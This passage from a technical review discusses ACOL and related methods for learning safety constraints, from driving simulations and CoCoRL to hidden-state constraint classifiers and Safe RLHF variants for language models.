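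Both papers briefly mention ACOL as a method for known rewards and a single unknown constraint, but a mixture of arms is a different kind of answer from a single arm. In the first case of the ten-arm example, the best mixture would use the highest-reward arm half the time and the only feasible arm the other half, making the average constraint value exactly 0. Meeting the constraint only on average may be fine for a meal plan, but a passenger is unlikely to accept a car that drives too roughly on half its trips.

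Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm comes closer to fixing ACOL's neglect of reward. It focuses on the arms with the highest apparent performance and rules out each arm by whichever test is easier. If the rewards are known, their lower bound gives the same 4,240 and 424 trials for the two cases above. The 4,240 figure is correct in their setting because "no feasible arm" is a possible answer.

In their simulations, the best order of testing depended on the problem. When every better-performing arm was clearly infeasible, testing feasibility first took 0.58 times as many trials as their algorithm. It took 3.13 times as many when all arms were feasible, and four times as many in a mixed case. Their method does not use shared features, so each arm adds to the number of trials it needs. This would be a considerable disadvantage with thousands of recipes and 30 features. They do not cite ACOL.

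A result by Bian and Tan, who do not discuss ACOL either, applies when a manufacturer has already paid for a fixed number of tastings. They prove that the probability of error, measured by their algorithm's own posterior distribution, eventually falls like exp(−NΓ) after N trials, and that no method can achieve a faster rate. If the reward is known and the noise has standard deviation 1, Γ equals 1/(2H_CLB), so both versions of the problem depend on H_CLB. In the ten-arm example, dividing the probability of error by about 2.7 eventually takes 2,000 more trials in the first case and 200 more in the second.

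## Does learning constraints help systems follow human preferences?

In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues found that driving rules expressed as a constraint worked unchanged when the goal changed or the road was blocked, while the same rules expressed as a penalty needed a new weight each time. This supports using constraints to represent preferences. It is weaker evidence for learning constraints from people, because a formula supplied the feedback and the comparison used the true constraint rather than a learned one. Other researchers have since learned constraints for robots and language models, mostly with methods quite different from ACOL.

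### The driving simulation

The simulator comes from earlier research on learning rewards from people. It has a three-lane highway, the learner's car and a second car on a fixed path. Each arm is a controller, here a list of 20 steering and acceleration commands. A list is enough because the simulation has no randomness. Lindner and colleagues computed the controllers beforehand with a search that samples many lists, keeps the best and samples again near those.

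The known reward in the base scenario is −(v − 0.4)² per step, so the car does best at a speed of 0.4 in the simulator's units. The unknown constraint adds up the costs of breaking six rules:

| Broken rule | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Keep away from other cars | up to 1.08 |
| Don't drive backwards | 0.5 |
| Stay on the street | 0.3 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0.3 |
| Stay in a lane | up to 0.05 |
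| Stay aligned with the street | up to 0.02 |

The total over the drive must be at most 1. A controller that otherwise keeps the rules may therefore speed for three steps (0.9), or reverse for one step and speed for another (0.8), although most passengers would probably object to any reversing on a highway. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a single constraint may not suit rules that don't add up in this way. They expect their ideas to extend to several linear constraints that must all hold, as some of the later bandit methods allow. The feedback would then also have to be more detailed, because a passenger who only calls a drive unacceptable doesn't say which rule the car broke.

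After each trial the learner receives a yes-or-no label. The researchers rescaled the constraint values to lie between −1 and 1, and set the probability of an "unacceptable" label to (φᵀx + 1)/2. With the limit moved to 0, as elsewhere in the paper, a controller is feasible if its probability of an "unacceptable" label is at most 50%, a much weaker requirement than the cookie manufacturer's 95%. A program drew the labels from this formula, using weights the researchers had chosen, and no people took part.

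### What the number of labels would mean for people

ACOL needed about 100,000 labels to find the best controller with its guarantee, the fewest of any guaranteed method. Lindner's thesis plots the others on a scale that runs to several million. Tuning the confidence intervals reduced the number of labels needed to about 1,000. Tuned intervals above a certain width led to the right controller every time, but without a guarantee.

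If a person takes ten seconds to watch and judge a drive, 100,000 labels take about 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, while 1,000 take just under three hours. A car manufacturer could collect either number. But it would be unreasonable to ask an owner for 100,000 labels so that a car can learn their taste, and even 1,000 would be a nuisance.

Real labels might also be less useful than the simulated ones. The formula generates a new random label each time the learner repeats a question, but a passenger who disliked a drive will probably dislike it again. Asking the same person twice would therefore add little, so the learner would need labels from many different people.

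In another respect, the formula may make the task look too hard. A drive that is 0.02 below the limit gets a bad label 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a drive exactly at the limit. By the lower bound in the previous section, a learner that tests only this drive needs about 10,000 labels to establish that it is feasible. Real passengers may agree far more often, with nearly everyone rejecting a drive that is clearly too rough. Without a study of real passengers, it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

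### Constraint or penalty?

Lindner and colleagues compared the two ways of stating the rules by keeping the rules the same and changing the situation. In one new scenario, the car has to pull over to the right instead of holding its speed. In the other, the goal stays the same, but three vehicles block the road. For each scenario, they found the best controller within the limit and the controllers that maximise θᵀx − w·φᵀx for various penalty weights w.

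A penalty carried over from the base scenario was too strong to let the car pull over, and too weak to keep it from trying to drive through the other vehicles on the blocked road. A car given a constraint instead pulled over when that was the goal and stopped in front of the blockage. Each scenario needed its own penalty weight, and even then the smallest weight that kept the car within the limit earned less reward than the constraint did.

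The weight has to change because it determines how much reward the car loses for breaking rules. Standing still loses 0.16 reward per step, so waiting for ten steps loses 1.6. If the car could cut through the blockage with a rule violation of 1.08, it would score higher by doing so at any weight below about 1.5. On an open road the car never faces that choice, so a smaller weight may be enough.

Reward can also be lost because even the best penalty weight may not select the best controller that satisfies the constraint. Suppose three controllers have rewards of 10, 6 and 5, and constraint values of 3, 0.9 and 0. With a limit of 1 on the constraint value, the second controller is the best choice. No penalty weight selects it, because the first controller scores highest at weights below about 1.67 and the third at weights above that.

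The test favors constraints because it assumes that the same limit is right in all three scenarios. If passengers would accept a closer pass when the road is blocked, the limit would need retuning instead of the weight. The test also used the true φ, so it shows what a perfectly learned constraint could do. The researchers ran their label-learning experiment separately in each scenario and did not use a constraint learned in one scenario in another.

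### What ACOL leaves unlearned

This result is in tension with how ACOL saves labels, though the paper does not discuss it. ACOL stops learning about an option as soon as the current reward rules it out. In the earlier cookie example, it dropped recipe D when the share of customers who disliked it could still have been anywhere from 2% to 9%. If the manufacturer later wants the cookie with the most protein, and that is D, the tastings have not shown whether customers accept it. Similarly, a learner looking for the best way to hold a speed may find out little about how much passengers mind a car leaving its lane, which matters a great deal for pulling over.

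This need not lead to unsafe choices. G-ACOL's confidence intervals hold for any feature vector, including those of controllers that were not on the original list, while ACOL's intervals cover only the original arms. When the goal changes, a learner using G-ACOL can see which options are still uncertain and ask about those. The danger comes from discarding the intervals and treating the estimate φ̂ as the true constraint.

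A manufacturer that expects many different goals might do better to measure every feature evenly from the start, as G-allocation does, even though the first answer would need more labels. ACOL's advantage is clearest when there is one decision to make.

### Learning from safe demonstrations

Lindner's thesis places ACOL in a wider programme on learning from human feedback. The first half covers rewards and includes Information Directed Reward Learning, an algorithm that limits the number of questions in much the same way as ACOL. It finds two policies (rules for choosing actions) that could each be the best and whose difference in reward is very uncertain, then selects the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most. The second half covers constraints and presents ACOL alongside Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

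CoCoRL, introduced by Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, needs no labels. It learns from demonstrations that are assumed to be safe, without knowing what each demonstrator wanted. For example, one driver may be turning left and another right, while both keep their distance from other cars. The method describes each driver's behaviour by its expected feature totals, such as the time spent above the speed limit. If the constraints are linear in these totals, any mixture of two safe behaviours is also safe. The method can therefore search within the smallest convex shape containing the demonstrations for the best behaviour under a new goal.

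If the totals are exact, everything inside that shape satisfies the true constraints, however many there are. If the program has to estimate the totals from samples, any violation stays below a small chosen amount with high probability. No larger region could have the same guarantee, because the true limits might lie exactly on the shape's edges. With enough near-optimal demonstrations of varied goals, the reward lost by staying inside the shape falls to zero.

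In the same paper, Lindner, Chen and colleagues strengthen the case against penalties by proving that in some problems no single penalty function, whatever its form or weight, makes the right behaviour optimal for two different goals.

The CoCoRL experiments also test transfer, which the ACOL experiments do not. At a simulated intersection, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. Lindner reports in the thesis that CoCoRL behaved safely in both tests and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. Methods that inferred a reward from the same demonstrations broke the rules. However, the demonstrations were computer-generated, and each result is based on five random seeds. When the search found no solution inside the safe region, the car defaulted to waiting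 before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward.

Lindner suggests combining the two methods by learning initial constraints from demonstrations, then refining them with ACOL's questions. This could ease the transfer problem, because demonstrations with varied goals would cover constraints that go untested with a single goal. According to the thesis, the main gap between all this work and real applications is the lack of longer studies with people.

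*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents ACL, a method that uses its uncertainty about the constraints to choose which demonstrations to request. In simulations and on robot hardware, ACL learned constraints more accurately, and from far fewer demonstrations, than methods that don't use this uncertainty. It requires people to demonstrate a whole behaviour, rather than only judge one as in ACOL.

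*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires even less human input. A person watches the robot and stops it when a run becomes unsafe. The method uses these stops to build a warning system guaranteed to flag a chosen share of the robot's future errors. The paper rules out an earlier method that requests safety labels while the robot is learning, because human labels are too scarce. ACOL's figure of 100,000 labels partly supports this objection.

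### Constraints inside a language model

This research connects to language models most clearly through CoCoRL, not ACOL's bandit algorithm. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) build on CoCoRL's result that linear constraints enclose a convex safe region. They look for such a region in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it chooses each word.

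The Safety Polytope method learns several linear constraints, which define a safe region, from texts labeled safe or unsafe. The labels can come from human annotators or from a record of which attacks on a model succeeded. A small network first turns each of the model's hidden states into features that are easier to interpret. If the features leave the safe region while the model is writing, the method shifts the hidden state back before the model produces its next word. The model's weights don't change.

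This method lacks CoCoRL's guarantee because it fits the boundary as a classifier, which can make mistakes. Computing the exact convex shape in so many dimensions would take far too long. Chen and colleagues tested the method on three open models against nine kinds of attack. It let through far fewer attacks than most of the six other defences and did not lower the models' scores on a broad knowledge test. An ordinary neural network of equal size was a more accurate classifier, with a test accuracy of 97.3% for Llama2-7B, compared with 91.2% for the polytope. But the constraints add a way to correct the model and some insight into its decisions, since individual constraints came to respond to different kinds of harm.

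Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, asked how many constraints are necessary. They first passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into features, only a few of which are active at once. They then used the same kind of labels but trained a separate set of constraints for each of 14 kinds of harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, two constraints worked best for 12 of the 14 kinds.

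The paper's figure of 96–99% accuracy per category is slightly too high. Its own table gives 94.9% for misinformation, and the version without instruction training reached only 80.6% for unethical behaviour. On a smaller model, using two constraints sometimes lowered accuracy. It was 83% for the child-abuse category, compared with 93% for five constraints without the autoencoder. The method does not guarantee safety, and Uehara and colleagues left attacks designed to evade it for later work.

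Both methods learn from a fixed collection of labelled texts. Neither chooses which text a person should judge next, which is the part of the problem that ACOL addresses. Lindner points out that choosing questions well requires reliable estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to obtain from very large networks.

### Separate models for reward and cost

Another group of methods changes how the language model is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harm. The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold. As in CBAI, the goal is separate from the limit, but here the system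 has to learn both.

Safe RLHF enforces the limit through a penalty. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the language model maximises reward − w · (cost − limit), and the weight w changes during training. Roughly, w rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below it. This automates the retuning that the fixed penalty needed in the driving test, but it takes a lot of computing. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

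A limit on the average also lets some harmful answers through, as long as enough others are harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several later variants, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model writes an answer.

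Comparisons are also a poor way to find out where a limit lies. Suppose nine drives out of ten have no cost and the tenth ends in a crash. People will rank the tenth drive last whether its cost is 3 or 30, but the average cost per drive is 0.3 if the crash costs 3, and 3 if it costs 30. If the limit is an average of 1, the ranking cannot show whether the driver is safe enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) found that the standard statistical model of comparisons tends to underestimate such rare, large costs, even when the learner also receives safe and unsafe labels.

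Li and colleagues' remedy is to push the estimated cost of unsafe examples well above the threshold instead of just over it. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the standard model produced a robot with a true cost of 27, while their model produced one with a true cost of 18.5 that earned nearly as much reward. In a smaller language model test, judged by another model, their method also did better than Safe RLHF on harmlessness. ACOL avoids this error because each of its labels concerns a single option, but it relies just as heavily on its own formula for how people answer. Li and colleagues assume that the feedback contains no mistakes, whereas ACOL treats every answer as noisy.

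*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) questions the division of preferences into goals and limits, arguing that real preferences are an unknown mixture of several objectives. Someone who prefers one drive to another may like its speed, its smoothness or both, and usually doesn't say which. Safe RLHF depends on the division because it needs separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and methods that infer constraints from demonstrations often need to know the demonstrator's goal. ACOL depends on it more than Safe RLHF does, because it needs an exact formula for the reward, and nobody has one for the helpfulness of an answer.
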